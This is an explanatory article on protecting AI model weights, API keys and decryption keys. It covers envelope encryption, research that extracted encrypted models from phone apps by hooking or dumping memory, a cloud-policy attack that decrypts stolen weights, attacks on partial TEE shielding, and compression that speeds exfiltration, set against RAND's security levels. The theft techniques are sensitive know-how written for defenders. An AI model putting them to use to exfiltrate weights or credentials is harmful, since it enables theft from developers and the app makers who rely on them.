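# Where to keep model weights, API credentials and decryption keys in deployed AI systems

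## What has to be kept secret, and from whom?

A deployed AI system is a trained model together with the software and machines through which people use it, such as a chatbot, a dictation app or a coding assistant. It depends on three kinds of secret. The weights are the numbers the model learned in training, and anyone who has them and the code to run them can run the model without its developer. An API (application programming interface) is the set of requests a service accepts from other programs, and an API credential is a key or token that a program sends to prove it may use the service, for instance a model that runs on another company's servers. Decryption material is the key that turns encrypted weights or user data (ciphertext) back into readable form (plaintext), or the means of obtaining that key.

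Four parties handle these secrets. The user has a client, meaning a phone, computer or browser and the software on it. The operator builds and runs the application. The developer owns the model. The infrastructure host, often a cloud company, owns or administers the physical machines. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design paper *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) lists only the model's owner, the data's owner and the service provider. An app built on another company's model adds a company between the user and the developer. One organisation can have several roles. A developer with its own chat app is also the operator, and a cloud company that sells access to other firms' models runs both the machines and the API.

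A party's access matters even when everybody trusts that party, because an intruder who breaks into its systems gets whatever that party could reach. For example, a thief who steals a cloud administrator's password may want the medical records stored there, even if the cloud company has no interest in them.

### One request, from the phone to the model and back

When a user pastes a hospital letter into a phone app that explains medical letters, the letter is in plaintext in the app's memory and on the screen. The app, the phone's operating system and anyone holding the unlocked phone can read it.

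The app then sends the letter to the operator's server over TLS (Transport Layer Security, the protocol that secures ordinary web traffic). The mobile network and everyone else along the route carry the letter as ciphertext.

TLS ends at the operator's server, which decrypts the letter, so the operator can read it and log it. If the operator rents the server, the host can get at the letter too, because a running program's data normally sits in memory as plaintext. According to the *Confidential Computing Primer* from the model developer Cohere, that data is exposed to the host's operating system, the hypervisor (the software that divides one physical machine among several customers) and anyone with privileged access to the machine.

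The operator's server adds its own instructions to the letter and attaches its API credential, which is also in plaintext in that server's memory. The model companies want the credential kept on the operator's server. OpenAI's *Best practices for API key safety* tells customers never to put a key in a browser or mobile app, and to route every request through their own server.

A separate TLS connection carries the request to the developer. The developer's systems decrypt it, check the credential and pass the text to a machine that has the model loaded. On that machine, the letter and the weights are both in plaintext. Ordinary methods require this because running a model means converting the text into numbers and multiplying those numbers by the weights, layer after layer. Pattern Labs and Anthropic explain that these operations need direct access to the values of the inputs and the weights,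 and give direct access to the output. Most of the arithmetic happens on graphics processors (GPUs), so the letter, the weights and all the intermediate results also pass through GPU memory. The developer can read all of this, and so can its hosting company if the developer rents the machines and has taken no special measures.

The answer returns by the same route as the letter, passing through the operator's server in plaintext. Copies may remain in logs or chat history, which the operator or developer usually encrypts on disk with a key it controls.

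The letter crossed two network connections as ciphertext and was in plaintext on at least three machines. The weights never left the developer's machines, and the user's phone never held the API credential. Each secret has its own trust boundary, which separates the components that may access it from those that must not. In this design, the boundary for the weights contains only the developer's model servers. The boundary for the credential contains the operator's server and the part of the developer's service that checks it. The boundary for the letter contains nearly the whole system, which may surprise the user who pasted it in.

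Key custody means who can use, copy, replace or destroy a key. Different people or programs can hold these powers. A program may have permission to use a key that it can never copy, and an administrator who has never seen a key may still be able to delete it, making the data encrypted with it permanently unreadable.

### Why encrypted systems still have plaintext in them

The Confidential Computing Consortium (2022), an industry group, uses the standard three states of data. Data is "in transit" while it moves across a network, "at rest" while it sits on a disk, and "in use" while a program works on it. TLS protects data in transit, and disk or file encryption protects it at rest.

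Encryption in transit protects against someone tapping the network between phone and server. Encryption at rest protects against someone who steals a disk, or who copies a storage bucket without getting the key. Neither helps against an intruder on the running server, because the server has already decrypted the traffic and the files to do its work. In *Confidential computing*, the European Data Protection Supervisor likewise notes that unauthorised people may read or alter data while a cloud service processes it in clear text.

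A popular model runs around the clock, so its weights are always in use, and every prompt is also in use while the model processes it. Data in use sits in ordinary server memory as plaintext unless the system uses one of two technologies. The first is a trusted execution environment (TEE), a processor mode that isolates a program's memory from the machine's own administrator. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026) pairs it with attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about which software is running inside. The second is homomorphic encryption, which lets a server compute directly on ciphertext, though Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged in 2025 that it was not yet mature enough for AI at the required scale and speed.

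### Envelope encryption and the key at the top

Encrypting a file of weights replaces one secret with a smaller one, the key. The encrypted file is safe to store almost anywhere, but the key must be protected. Encrypting the key only produces another key to protect. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, explains in its documentation that one key at the top of this chain has to remain in plaintext.

The usual arrangement, envelope encryption, has two layers. A data key encrypts the file, and a master key encrypts the data key. The master key stays in a key management service, a server that stores keys and decides which programs may use them. Call the weights file *W*, the data key *d* and the master key *k*. On AWS's service the steps run like this:

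1. A program asks the key management service for a data key. The service generates *d* and returns it twice, once in plaintext and once as Encrypt(*k*, *d*).
2. The program computes Encrypt(*d*, *W*), erases its plaintext copy of *d*, and stores the encrypted file and the encrypted data key side by side.
3. Later, a server that needs to run the model sends Encrypt(*k*, *d*) back to the service. If the server has permission, the service decrypts the data key and returns *d*.
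4. The server uses *d* to decrypt the file and loads *W* into memory.

The master key *k* is never sent to the server and is not used to encrypt the file itself. To change the master key, the owner therefore re-encrypts only the data key, which is a few dozen bytes, and leaves the file alone. This is useful for big files, such as the weights of a leading model, which can fill terabytes.

The service uses hardware security modules, which are tamper-resistant devices built to store keys and compute with them. AWS describes its modules as standalone appliances validated against a United States government standard. According to AWS, the master keys exist in plaintext only inside these modules and only while in use. At other times the service stores them encrypted, so someone who stole its disks would get only ciphertext.

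The data key has no such protection after step 3. AWS's *Generate data keys* says that the service does not store, manage or track data keys, and leaves their handling to the customer. The service can refuse the next request for *d*, but it cannot take back a copy of *d* that a server already has, or the decrypted weights in that server's memory.

With a key management service, decrypting a model also comes to depend on having authorisation in the service's policy rather than knowing the key, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic. In their example, an attacker takes over the administrator account of a developer that uses AWS, finds the encrypted weights in a storage bucket and identifies the master key that protects them. The attacker then edits the policy to grant himself permission to decrypt, and decrypts the weights without the master key ever leaving its hardware.

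The developer can move the key management service to a separate machine, out of reach of the cloud account. It then has to build the service securely, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic expect to be hard, and protect the connection to it across an outside network. They also suggest running the service inside the TEE that runs the model, so that the key never leaves the TEE, though this takes still more engineering. For especially risky models, they raise the option of keeping the service offline until a server needs to load the weights. Whichever option the developer chooses, they want a log of every decryption.

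In all these designs, a party that holds the ciphertext, the key and the machine that decrypts can read the data. A company can hold all three and still truthfully describe its customers' data as encrypted. Some parties can read the data without holding all three. Anyone with a computer can do so if they have the ciphertext and the key, and the administrator of an ordinary machine can do so once somebody else sends the ciphertext and the key to that machine. To shut a party out, a design has to keep the key away from that party and keep the decrypted data out of any memory the party can read.

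### What the owner can do after a loss

If a model's weights are stolen, its developer can train a successor, but it cannot switch off the stolen copy, update it or see what people do with it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organisation RAND (2024), counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. It cited press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

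Model weights are worth stealing because running a model costs far less than training one. RAND lists only two things a thief needs besides the weights. One is the model's architecture, the arrangement of its layers, which the thief might infer from the structure of the weights. The other is computing power to run the model, which RAND put at under half a US cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). By comparison, RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Those models date from 2023, and prices have changed since.

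A stolen API credential is a less serious loss than stolen model weights, because the thief can send requests to the model but has no copy of it. Every request still goes through the developer's servers, where the developer can refuse it. The owner can also revoke the credential and issue a new one, which makes the old one useless. Revocation doesn't undo harm already done, including the exposure of any data the thief has read. OpenAI lists unexpected charges, lost data, a used-up monthly quota and interrupted service among the possible results of a stolen key. It recommends an expiry date on every key, which limits how long a thief can use one if nobody notices the theft.

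Barker and Barker (2025) warn in *Recommendation for Key Management*, a draft that the US standards institute NIST issued for comment, that anyone who obtains a data-encryption key can decrypt past as well as future information encrypted under it. Suppose an operator has encrypted two years of chat histories with one key, and the key leaks today. The operator can revoke the key so that no new conversations are encrypted under it, and can re-encrypt the old ones under a fresh key. But re-encryption protects only the copies the operator still controls. A thief who copied the encrypted archive last year, when he couldn't decrypt it, can read it now with the leaked key.

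The useful precautions are therefore those taken before the theft. Barker and Barker advise limiting how long a key stays in service and how much data it protects, for example by giving each person's data its own key. They also advise destroying keys that nobody needs any more. They call an undetected compromise the worst kind, since no one revokes a key they believe is safe.

A stolen login can lead to stolen weights. In the AWS example above, the attacker began with an administrator's login, which the developer could have cancelled in minutes. The attacker used it to gain access to the decryption key and decrypt the weights. A login that can change a decryption policy therefore needs about as much protection as the weights.

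### Three places to put a secret

A secret is client-side if it is kept on the user's device, operator-side if it is kept by the organisation that runs the application, and central if it is kept on the developer's servers. The trade-offs between these locations differ for each secret.

| Secret | Client-side | Operator-side | Central |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The app stores the model on the phone and runs it there | The operator runs its own copy of the model | The model runs only on the developer's servers |
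| API credential | The app carries the credential | The operator's server adds the credential to each request | The developer's servers keep the credentials with which a model calls other services |
| Decryption material | The user's device holds the key | The operator controls the key | The developer controls the key |

The table has no column for the infrastructure host because renting machines does not change who the secret is meant for. However, renting may give the host a way to reach the secret in the cases covered by either of the last two columns.

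In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) contrast weights, which are a discrete digital object, with the know-how behind a model, which spreads through code, documents, conversations and people's heads. A developer can therefore keep the weights on a few well-guarded servers. It may not want to, because a model that runs on the user's phone can work without a network connection and without sending the user's data anywhere.

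One system can use all three columns at once. The medical-letter app might leave the weights with the developer, keep the API credential on the operator's server, and encrypt the chat history with a key that exists only on the user's phone. A thief who copied the stored histories from the operator could not read them. But when the user asks a follow-up question, the phone decrypts the earlier conversation and sends it as context, so the operator and the developer can both read it again while the model generates the answer.

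## Can model weights be kept secret on a user's device?

When a developer ships a model inside an app, everyone who installs the app receives a copy of the weights. The developer can encrypt that copy, but the phone has to decrypt it to run the model. Encryption therefore protects the weights from people who have only the file, but much less from an owner who has full control of the phone.

### How an encrypted model reaches the phone's memory

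Core ML is Apple's framework for running models on iPhones, iPads and Macs. It has offered encryption since 2020, and Apple's *Use model deployment and security with Core ML* (2020) takes developers through the steps:

1. The developer requests a key through Xcode, Apple's programming tool. Apple's servers generate the key, keep it, and send the developer a copy as a file.
2. Xcode compiles the model into the form that the phone runs and encrypts the result. The encrypted model travels inside the app package or as a separate download.
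3. When the app first loads the model, the phone's operating system fetches the key from Apple and stores it.
4. Core ML decrypts the model into memory and runs it. The file on disk stays encrypted.
5. On later loads the operating system uses the stored key, so the phone needs no network connection.

Apple, the developer's team, and every phone that has loaded the model now have copies of the key. Apple suggests that the team keep its copy in a secure shared repository. A thief who broke into that repository could decrypt the model from any copy of the app without attacking a phone.

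The copy on the phone is harder to get. In *From .mlmodel to encrypted .mlmodelc*, the security consultant Pastuszak (2026) found that Core ML encrypts models with AES-128, a standard cipher. FairPlay, Apple's copy-protection system for media and apps, manages the key and decrypts the model, and Apple has heavily obfuscated its code. Pastuszak could not extract the key, but he attached a debugger to the running app and called the model's prediction functions with his own inputs. He could then use someone else's encrypted model without copying its weights.

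The weights themselves are exposed at step 4, because the phone, like a server, must hold them in plaintext to run the model. A standard iPhone stops its owner from reading a program's memory, but an owner who has jailbroken the phone (removed Apple's restrictions) can in principle read it.

*Breaking SafetyCore* (2025) describes an easier method than searching through memory. The attacker uses a tool such as Frida, which inserts code into running programs, to intercept the function that loads the model and save a copy of the data it receives. Most software libraries that run models are open source, so this function is fairly easy to find. The method also works when an app downloads its model each time and never writes it to disk. FairPlay can make the attack more laborious but doesn't prevent it.

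Apple's design also limits what a developer can do after a leak. Apple's servers could withhold the key from a phone that has never loaded the model, but a phone that already has the key can use it without contacting the servers again.

Honest users can also lose access to a model if its key has to be fetched from a server. In July 2025, a developer wrote on the Apple Developer Forums (2025) that all of the team's users got a key-fetching error one day and that models loaded normally the next. The team suspected an outage at Apple. It is unclear why existing users had trouble if only the first load needs the network, and the developer didn't explain it.

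Apple now directs developers of the newest kinds of model to Core AI, which it announced in June 2026. InfoQ's *Apple Launches Core AI for Apple-Silicon Optimized On-Device Generative AI* (2026) calls it the official successor to Core ML. The overview page for Apple's *Core ML* still has a section on model encryption, but the equivalent page for Apple's *Core AI* lists topics on caching, compiling and debugging models and none on encrypting them. Developers who rely on encryption should check what Core AI offers before moving.

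### What researchers have extracted from real apps

Many developers have shipped their models without encryption. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) examined 46,753 popular Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese app stores. A scanner searched each package for machine-learning libraries and model files, then measured how random the bytes in each file were, because encrypted data looks almost perfectly random. Of the 1,468 apps found to have models on the device, 602 (41%) left them in plaintext, so a thief needed only to download and unpack the app. Encryption was least common on Google Play, where 26% of apps with on-device models encrypted them, compared with 66% in the Chinese store 360 Mobile Assistant.

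The researchers then tried to extract the encrypted models using Frida on a phone they controlled. A model is fully decrypted by the time an app frees the memory holding it, so their tool copied large blocks of memory just before the app freed them. It recognised models by common names for parts of a neural network, such as "conv1" and "relu". If the format was unfamiliar, it looked for a block the same size as the encrypted file. The researchers found plaintext models in memory even where developers had encrypted them several times or had also encrypted the app's code.

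Sun and colleagues say in their summary that they extracted models from 66% of the apps with protection. They separately report that 18 distinct models they recovered were present in 347 apps, or 43% of the apps with protected models. The 18 models were in so many apps because app makers often license the same model from a specialist vendor. One vendor's model for liveness detection, which checks that a camera is looking at a live person and not a photograph, was in 81 apps. A thief who extracts such a model from one app can practise fooling it in private, then try the same tricks on the other apps that use it.

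Sun and colleagues kept their tools simple to see what a moderately skilled thief could do, and they regard their results as a lower bound. Later evidence is more mixed. The review *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026) describes a study that extracted 16,500 models from more than 200,000 Android apps. Taking models straight from app packages succeeded for 48.81% of them. Methods that read memory, or that infer a model from side channels (traces such as timing), worked on test systems but often failed on real apps. The review attributes this to poor reproducibility, so the failures may reflect the quality of the published tools more than the strength of the apps' defences. Either way, an encrypted model on a phone is not always easy to steal, even though the phone's owner can in principle read it.

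A thief can profit from a model without understanding it. According to the same review, an automated tool called DeMistify extracted models and wrote scripts to reuse them, succeeding for 1,250 of 1,511 top apps.

The newest study, *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (Agyemang, Asante and colleagues, 2026), covers the models that Apple builds into its own operating systems, such as text-message filters and battery predictors. It collected 1,137 Core ML files from six system images and two devices, and found readable weights in 368 of them and no encryption that its software could recognise. The files include many duplicates, because Apple ships the same model on several platforms. Some of the evidence is also weak, because 43 of the 281 blocks counted as raw weights passed the test only on samples in which every number was the same.

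Apple apparently didn't use Core ML encryption on the files studied in *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, so the paper doesn't test it. Apple may have decided that a rival would gain little from a copy of its text-message filter.

Agyemang and colleagues also tested tampering by changing 16 bytes in a small model on a jailbroken virtual iPhone. The model helps choose what the phone suggests to its user. Its prediction flipped on seven of eight test inputs, and the researchers found no check that would have detected the change. By their analysis, an attacker with administrator rights on an ordinary iPhone could read every system model but would need control of the startup process to modify one.

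### Shielding part of a model in the phone's TEE

Many phones have a trusted execution environment (TEE). If the whole model ran there, even a jailbroken operating system could not directly read the weights, but the model would run slowly. Sun and colleagues found that 54% of the apps with on-device models used the phone's graphics processor, which code inside a phone's TEE cannot easily reach. Zhang and colleagues (2023) report in *No Privacy Left Outside* that running a whole model inside a TEE can make it up to fifty times slower. On most phones the manufacturer also decides what may run in the TEE, so an ordinary app developer cannot use it without the manufacturer's permission.

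Partial shielding is a compromise in which the developer keeps some of the model's layers inside the TEE and runs the rest on the graphics processor at full speed. For example, a phone might run a photo through the early layers on the graphics processor, then pass the intermediate numbers to the TEE, where the last layers produce the answer. The phone's owner can read the layers outside the TEE and the numbers that pass in and out of it, but not the weights inside. The developer assumes that the exposed layers are of little use without the hidden ones.

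Zhang and colleagues tested that assumption against the published schemes and found that it often fails. Developers often build commercial models by training a public model further on private data. An attacker can download a public model with the same structure, copy in the weights visible outside the TEE, and use the public weights in place of the hidden ones. The attacker then trains this hybrid on answers collected from the real model until it behaves similarly. Zhang and colleagues also tried membership inference, or working out whether a particular record was in the training data. The existing schemes were vulnerable to both attacks. Hiding more layers helped but slowed the model, and the best place to split it varied by model and data set, so developers had no general rule for choosing one.

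TEESlice, a design by Zhang and colleagues, separates the public and private parts of a model before training. The developer starts with a public model, whose weights are not secret, and leaves it outside the trusted execution environment (TEE). All the private training goes into small added pieces, which stay inside. Zhang and colleagues report that this protects the model as well as putting all of it in the TEE, with less than a tenth of the overhead of earlier schemes that shield only part of a model. An attacker can still try to imitate even a fully shielded model from its answers, as with a model on a server.

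*TensorShield* (2025) shields only the blocks of a finished model's weights that it identifies as critical. The paper reports that this fully defends against model stealing and membership inference with no loss of accuracy. It also reports running 5.85 times faster than earlier schemes on average, and up to 25.35 times faster. Speed can be measured directly, but the security claim is harder to establish because a defence that beat every attack tested in the paper may still fail against a new one.

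ArrowCloak, a related defence, disguises the weights outside the TEE to make them less useful to anyone who copies them. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) breaks it by exploiting low-rank structure, a regularity that lets a few lists of numbers describe a much larger table. The survey by Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, judges that existing defences for models on phones remain partial, noticeably slow the models and make them harder to deploy. It also finds that many published attacks assume more access than an attacker may have. Partial shielding can make theft more expensive, which may be enough for a model with a short commercial life.

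### What program obfuscation can promise

A developer might try to protect a model without special hardware by obfuscating it, which means rewriting it so that it gives the same answers but nobody can understand how it works. Ordinary commercial obfuscation renames the model's parts or scrambles the code around it. Sun and colleagues did not count this as protection, because a thief can run a model without understanding it.

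Cryptographers have asked whether a stronger kind of obfuscation could be proven secure. The ideal, called virtual black-box obfuscation, requires that anything an attacker can efficiently learn from a program's obfuscated code, they could also learn by running the program on inputs of their choice and looking at the outputs. For a model, having the file would then reveal no more than sending queries to a server.

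Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2001), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, proved that no method can achieve this for every program. The core of their proof is a pair of programs built around two long random secrets, *a* and *b*:

- *C*(*x*) outputs *b* if *x* = *a*, and 0 for every other input.
- *D*(*Q*) takes another program *Q* as its input, runs *Q* on *a*, and outputs 1 if the result is *b* and 0 otherwise.

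An attacker who has obfuscated code for both *C* and *D* can run *D* on the code of *C*. The result is 1 for the original *C*, but 0 if *C* has been replaced with a program that always outputs 0. The attacker can therefore tell the two cases apart, however well the obfuscator has scrambled the code.

If he can only send inputs and see outputs, *C* returns 0 every time, just as its replacement does, unless he guesses *a*. *D* doesn't help him, because he has no code for *C* to give it, and he can't write a program that outputs *b* on input *a* without knowing the secrets. So he can learn something from the code that he can't learn from queries. The full proof combines *C* and *D* into one program and also covers programs that accept only short inputs.

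The theorem rules out an obfuscator that works for all programs. It doesn't show that a particular neural network's weights are impossible to hide, since *C* and *D* are contrived and an image classifier does nothing like them. Cryptographers have found ways to obfuscate some simple kinds of program, such as a password check. But a developer who wants a guarantee for a neural network needs a proof about neural networks, because no general method can provide that guarantee.

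The 2001 paper also proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs are the same size and give the same output on every input, nobody should be able to tell which of them an obfuscated program came from. Garg, Gentry and colleagues published the first candidate construction in 2013, and Jain, Lin and Sahai showed in 2020 how to build one from well-studied assumptions. It was a major result in cryptography, but it doesn't give developers a practical way to hide weights.

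Cryptographic obfuscation guarantees only that the obfuscated model hides its weights about as well as the best equivalent program of similar size. If every such program reveals the weights, the obfuscated one may too, and nobody has shown that a large neural network has an equivalent that hides them. The known constructions with this guarantee are also far too slow for the billions of multiplications that a language model performs for each word.

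Perfect obfuscation might stop a thief from inspecting the model or training it further, but he could still copy the program and use it without paying the developer. Preventing that would require something outside the program, such as hardware that keeps it from running on other devices.

### Why put a model on the device anyway?

The main reason to run a model on the user's device is to protect the user's data. If the medical-letter app ran its model on the phone, the letter could stay there, and neither the operator nor the developer would need to see it. The app would also need no API credential for the model, so a thief who took the app apart would not find one. Huang and colleagues add that local models respond faster, because nothing has to cross a network, and that they work offline. The developer also doesn't have to pay for a server to process each request.

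A local model keeps data private only if the rest of the app does. Sun and colleagues found 182 apps that used both local and remote models. According to Apple's *What's new in AI & machine learning*, its Foundation Models framework gives apps access to the on-device model behind Apple Intelligence and can also send requests to cloud models such as Claude and Gemini. A user who knows that an app uses this framework therefore still can't tell whether a given prompt will stay on the device or go to the cloud.

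Apple Intelligence is one of the most widely distributed products with an on-device model. Developers can also use Core AI to ship their own models, from compact vision models to large generative ones. On Android, Google's SafetyCore classifies sensitive images on the phone, and *Breaking SafetyCore* recovered its model from stored files, without needing to intercept anything in memory. Google also publishes the Gemma 4 models, two of which, E2B and E4B, are meant for phones.

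Anyone can download Gemma's weights, so a thief gains nothing by extracting them from an app. An app maker that uses them unchanged can skip encryption and still get the privacy benefits of running the model on the user's device, though it should check that nobody has tampered with the file. If it trains Gemma further on private data, it has new weights to keep secret, and they may reveal something about that data.

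The hardest cases are models that guard against fraud. A bank may prefer to check customers' faces on their phones because the check is quick and the video stays private. But a fraudster who extracts the model can test fake faces against it as often as he likes, without the bank seeing the failed attempts. Sun and colleagues found that liveness detection was the most common use of on-device models in the apps they studied, and found no security-critical uses among the remote models.

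## How are weights protected on the developer's own servers?

A developer that keeps a model on its own servers sends users only the model's answers, not its weights, so a thief can't take his time attacking the weights on his own phone. He has to break into the developer's systems, recruit an employee or get physical access to the machines, and then copy out a very large file before anyone notices. However, the developer's servers are worth far more effort to an attacker than a single phone.

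### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 report provides a common standard for judging how well weights are protected. RAND researchers interviewed 32 experts, including security staff from AI companies and government, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from cracking passwords to armed break-ins. They sorted attackers into five classes by skill and resources, and described a security level (SL) for each class. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

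| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Access control, multifactor login, basic encryption of the weights |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, keys in a key management system, logs of sensitive access, outside security tests |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Few managed copies, narrow interfaces to the weights, approval by several people, background checks |
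| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Physically separate servers for the weights, traffic limits built into hardware, TEEs when available |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Networks with no outside connection, or tamper-proof devices that run the model but cannot output its weights |

SL4 and SL5 differ in how much priority a state gives to stealing the weights. RAND assigns an operation to SL4 if a leading state can carry out more than a hundred like it in a year, and to SL5 if it is one of the handful that the most capable states treat as priorities. SL3 is the first level to include insider threats, which RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a developer that has reached only SL2.

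The security levels (SLs) are based on expert judgement. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed increasingly about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation.

### Few copies, and few ways to reach them

A thief needs only one copy of the weights, so a copy that a researcher left on an unmonitored test server could let the thief bypass the defences around the main servers. At SL3, RAND calls for keeping the weights in a small number of centrally managed locations and preventing employees from making extra copies on their own. A location may still contain many machines, because a popular service has to load the same weights onto many servers at once.

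Employees also need to work with the model, and many of their usual tools give them the whole file. RAND names popular software for debugging models and for studying how they work internally. It suggests three safer ways to give people access:

- Employees use only functions that the security team has reviewed. The function behind a chatbot, for example, accepts text and returns text.
- Researchers run any code they like on a server that holds the weights, but the server lets out very little data. RAND's example is 400 kilobytes an hour, at which a terabyte would take about 285 years.
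- Researchers work freely on a computer with no outside connections, in a room where security staff stop anyone from bringing in or taking out electronic devices.

Reviewing functions is hard because a function that returns a single weight reveals almost nothing in one call, but an employee could run it repeatedly to collect them all. A closed room avoids that problem but costs more, and a large research team may not fit in one.

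### Approval by two people

RAND would let no more than 20 people copy the weights, and each full copy would need approval from several people, including a senior executive. Two people would also have to approve any change to sensitive code. In the AWS example earlier, the attacker used one administrator account to change a decryption policy. Requiring a second person to approve such changes would have stopped him, unless he had taken over that person's account too.

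Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described its controls on access to weights in a May 2025 report on its security. An employee who needs access logs in with a physical security key, gives a reason and asks a second person for approval. The permission expires after a limited time. These controls make it less likely that someone with a stolen login could take the weights.

The rule works only if nobody can bypass it. RAND warns about software that lets a user force a change through without approval, and about files that employees can open without using the approval tool. An attacker who controls two employees' computers could also propose a change from one and approve it from the other overnight. At SL4, RAND adds a delay of at least 24 hours so that other people can see the change and block it. The delay may also help against two colluding employees.

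Because these controls slow developers' research, the experts disagreed about how many people need access to the weights. Some told RAND that weights cannot be secure unless that number falls to the low tens. Others thought such a cut was unnecessary or unworkable.

### Limits on outgoing traffic

An attacker who reaches the weights still has to get them out, and the size of the file helps the developer. Suppose a model has one trillion parameters, or individual weights, and each takes up one byte. The file is then 1 terabyte (TB), which is 8 trillion bits. Dividing the size by the speed of the connection gives the time needed to send it:

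- At 1 gigabit per second, 8 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁹ = 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours.
- At 10 megabits per second, 8 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁷ = 800,000 seconds, or about 9.3 days.

At the higher speed, the weights could be gone overnight. At the lower speed, the security team has more than a week to notice.

RAND suggests a far lower limit for SL4, perhaps 5% of the size of the weights per year across all connections. For the 1 TB model, that is 50 gigabytes (GB) a year, so a full copy would take 20 years. RAND wants hardware to enforce the limit, for instance through cables that can carry only a little data, so that an attacker who controls the software can't raise it.

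Answers to customers also count towards the limit. A limit of fifty gigabytes a year allows about 1,600 bytes a second, or roughly 260 words of plain English, shared among everyone using those servers. A popular chatbot would need far more. RAND reports a heated debate about traffic limits, which some experts considered extremely useful and compatible with normal service, while others considered them ineffective and very harmful to it. RAND says the right threshold needs more research.

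Shorter answers would ease the conflict. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) had a model restate its answers briefly and then compressed the text, reducing the answers to about 3% of their original size. A developer using this method could serve about thirty times as many answers under the same limit.

Rinberg and colleagues also tested a more extreme method, modelled on the game Twenty Questions. A small model drafts an answer and generates ten yes-or-no questions about it. A large model answers them using only ten bits, and the small model revises its draft. In a secure data centre, the large model could stay inside the protected area while the small one ran outside.

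The small model fixed 23% to 72% of the problems that it had got wrong but the large model could solve on the easier tests, and 7% to 38% on the harder ones. But when the small model answered its own questions, it did almost as well on most tests and better on two. Much of the gain seems to come from giving the small model more time to work, and ten bits from the large model are not yet a substitute for its full answer.

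Compression helps thieves as well. RAND points out that a model can perform decently with only four bits per weight, which would halve the 1 TB file. In models with many specialised parts, a quarter of the weights might be enough to give a thief dangerous capabilities. RAND advises developers to assume that the useful part of the file is at most a tenth of the whole, which would cut the 20 years in the example to two. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) estimates from experiments on small open models that heavy compression could shorten a theft from months to days.

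A patient thief may keep his traffic low enough to look normal, so an alarm that reacts to sudden surges will miss him. A fixed limit on the total data leaving the server still slows him down, which gives the developer more chances to catch him. The model may be out of date by the time he has a full copy. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking whether the model would have produced the answers that leave the server, since hiding stolen data in them changes them.

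Network limits don't stop someone from carrying the weights out of the building, and a memory card the size of a fingernail can hold a terabyte. RAND's recommendations for SL4 include banning phones, laptops and USB sticks from the area around the protected servers.

### What developers promise and what outsiders have checked

Several developers have published safety frameworks in which they promise stronger protections as their models become more dangerous. In 2024, RAND found that these frameworks did not yet include concrete security plans. Anthropic has since given more detail. In May 2025, it released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter standard, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), although it had not established that the model was dangerous enough to require that standard.

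The standard required Anthropic to be highly protected against most attackers trying to steal its weights. These included criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, ordinary insiders and state-sponsored groups carrying out untargeted attacks. Anthropic excluded targeted attacks by states, sophisticated insiders and employees whom a state had recruited or coerced. The standard is close to RAND's SL3, though RAND doesn't make the same exception for sophisticated insiders.

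Anthropic says it uses more than 100 security controls. In 2025, it described its traffic limits as preliminary, but expected eventually to set them so low that an attacker would find it very difficult to remove the weights undetected, even after breaking into much of its system. It also said it would keep improving its defences against sophisticated insiders, and that 5.2% of its employees worked in security or related jobs. RAND's figure for SL3 is 5% of staff or two dozen people, whichever is larger.

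Outside auditors have checked some of these protections. Anthropic holds several certifications that required audits, including ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. Outside experts also audited an early design of its ASL-3 controls and suggested important improvements. Certification shows that a company has a recognised security programme and follows it, but not that the programme would stop a criminal gang from stealing the weights. Customers have no easy way to find out whether it would.

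In *Security*, a 2025 talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. She said this information was not public, so her estimate is an informed guess, and it is now more than a year old.

RAND thought that no developer could reach SL5 in 2024 and that some of the necessary measures might take five years to develop. One of its proposals was a device like a hardware security module that would hold the weights themselves and run the model inside. RAND knew of no such device.

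RAND has since become more optimistic about specially built facilities. Its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) says that developers could build an SL5 data centre for running trained models today with proven technology. The design divides the system into strictly separate parts and uses data diodes, which are links that physically carry data in only one direction. The drawbacks are limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND therefore recommends such centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and does not present them as a replacement for the servers behind an ordinary chatbot. It also calls for detailed design work and prototypes, so the security of a finished centre remains to be tested.

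In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) try to turn the SL5 idea into rules that a developer can follow. This first version of the standard is for AI data centres, and they want it to be easy to update and to hinder researchers' work as little as possible.

### What the central servers leave exposed

Some people must keep access to the weights, and background checks won't identify everyone who might steal them. RAND cites a US Department of Defense report on employees convicted of taking data from their employers. In almost 40% of the cases, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. RAND therefore wants developers to train employees to recognise and report such behaviour.

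A developer that rents its machines also has to guard the weights against the staff of the company that runs them. Anthropic requires partners that host its models to have equivalent controls, including approval by several people and protection against insiders. A TEE can add further protection against the host's staff.

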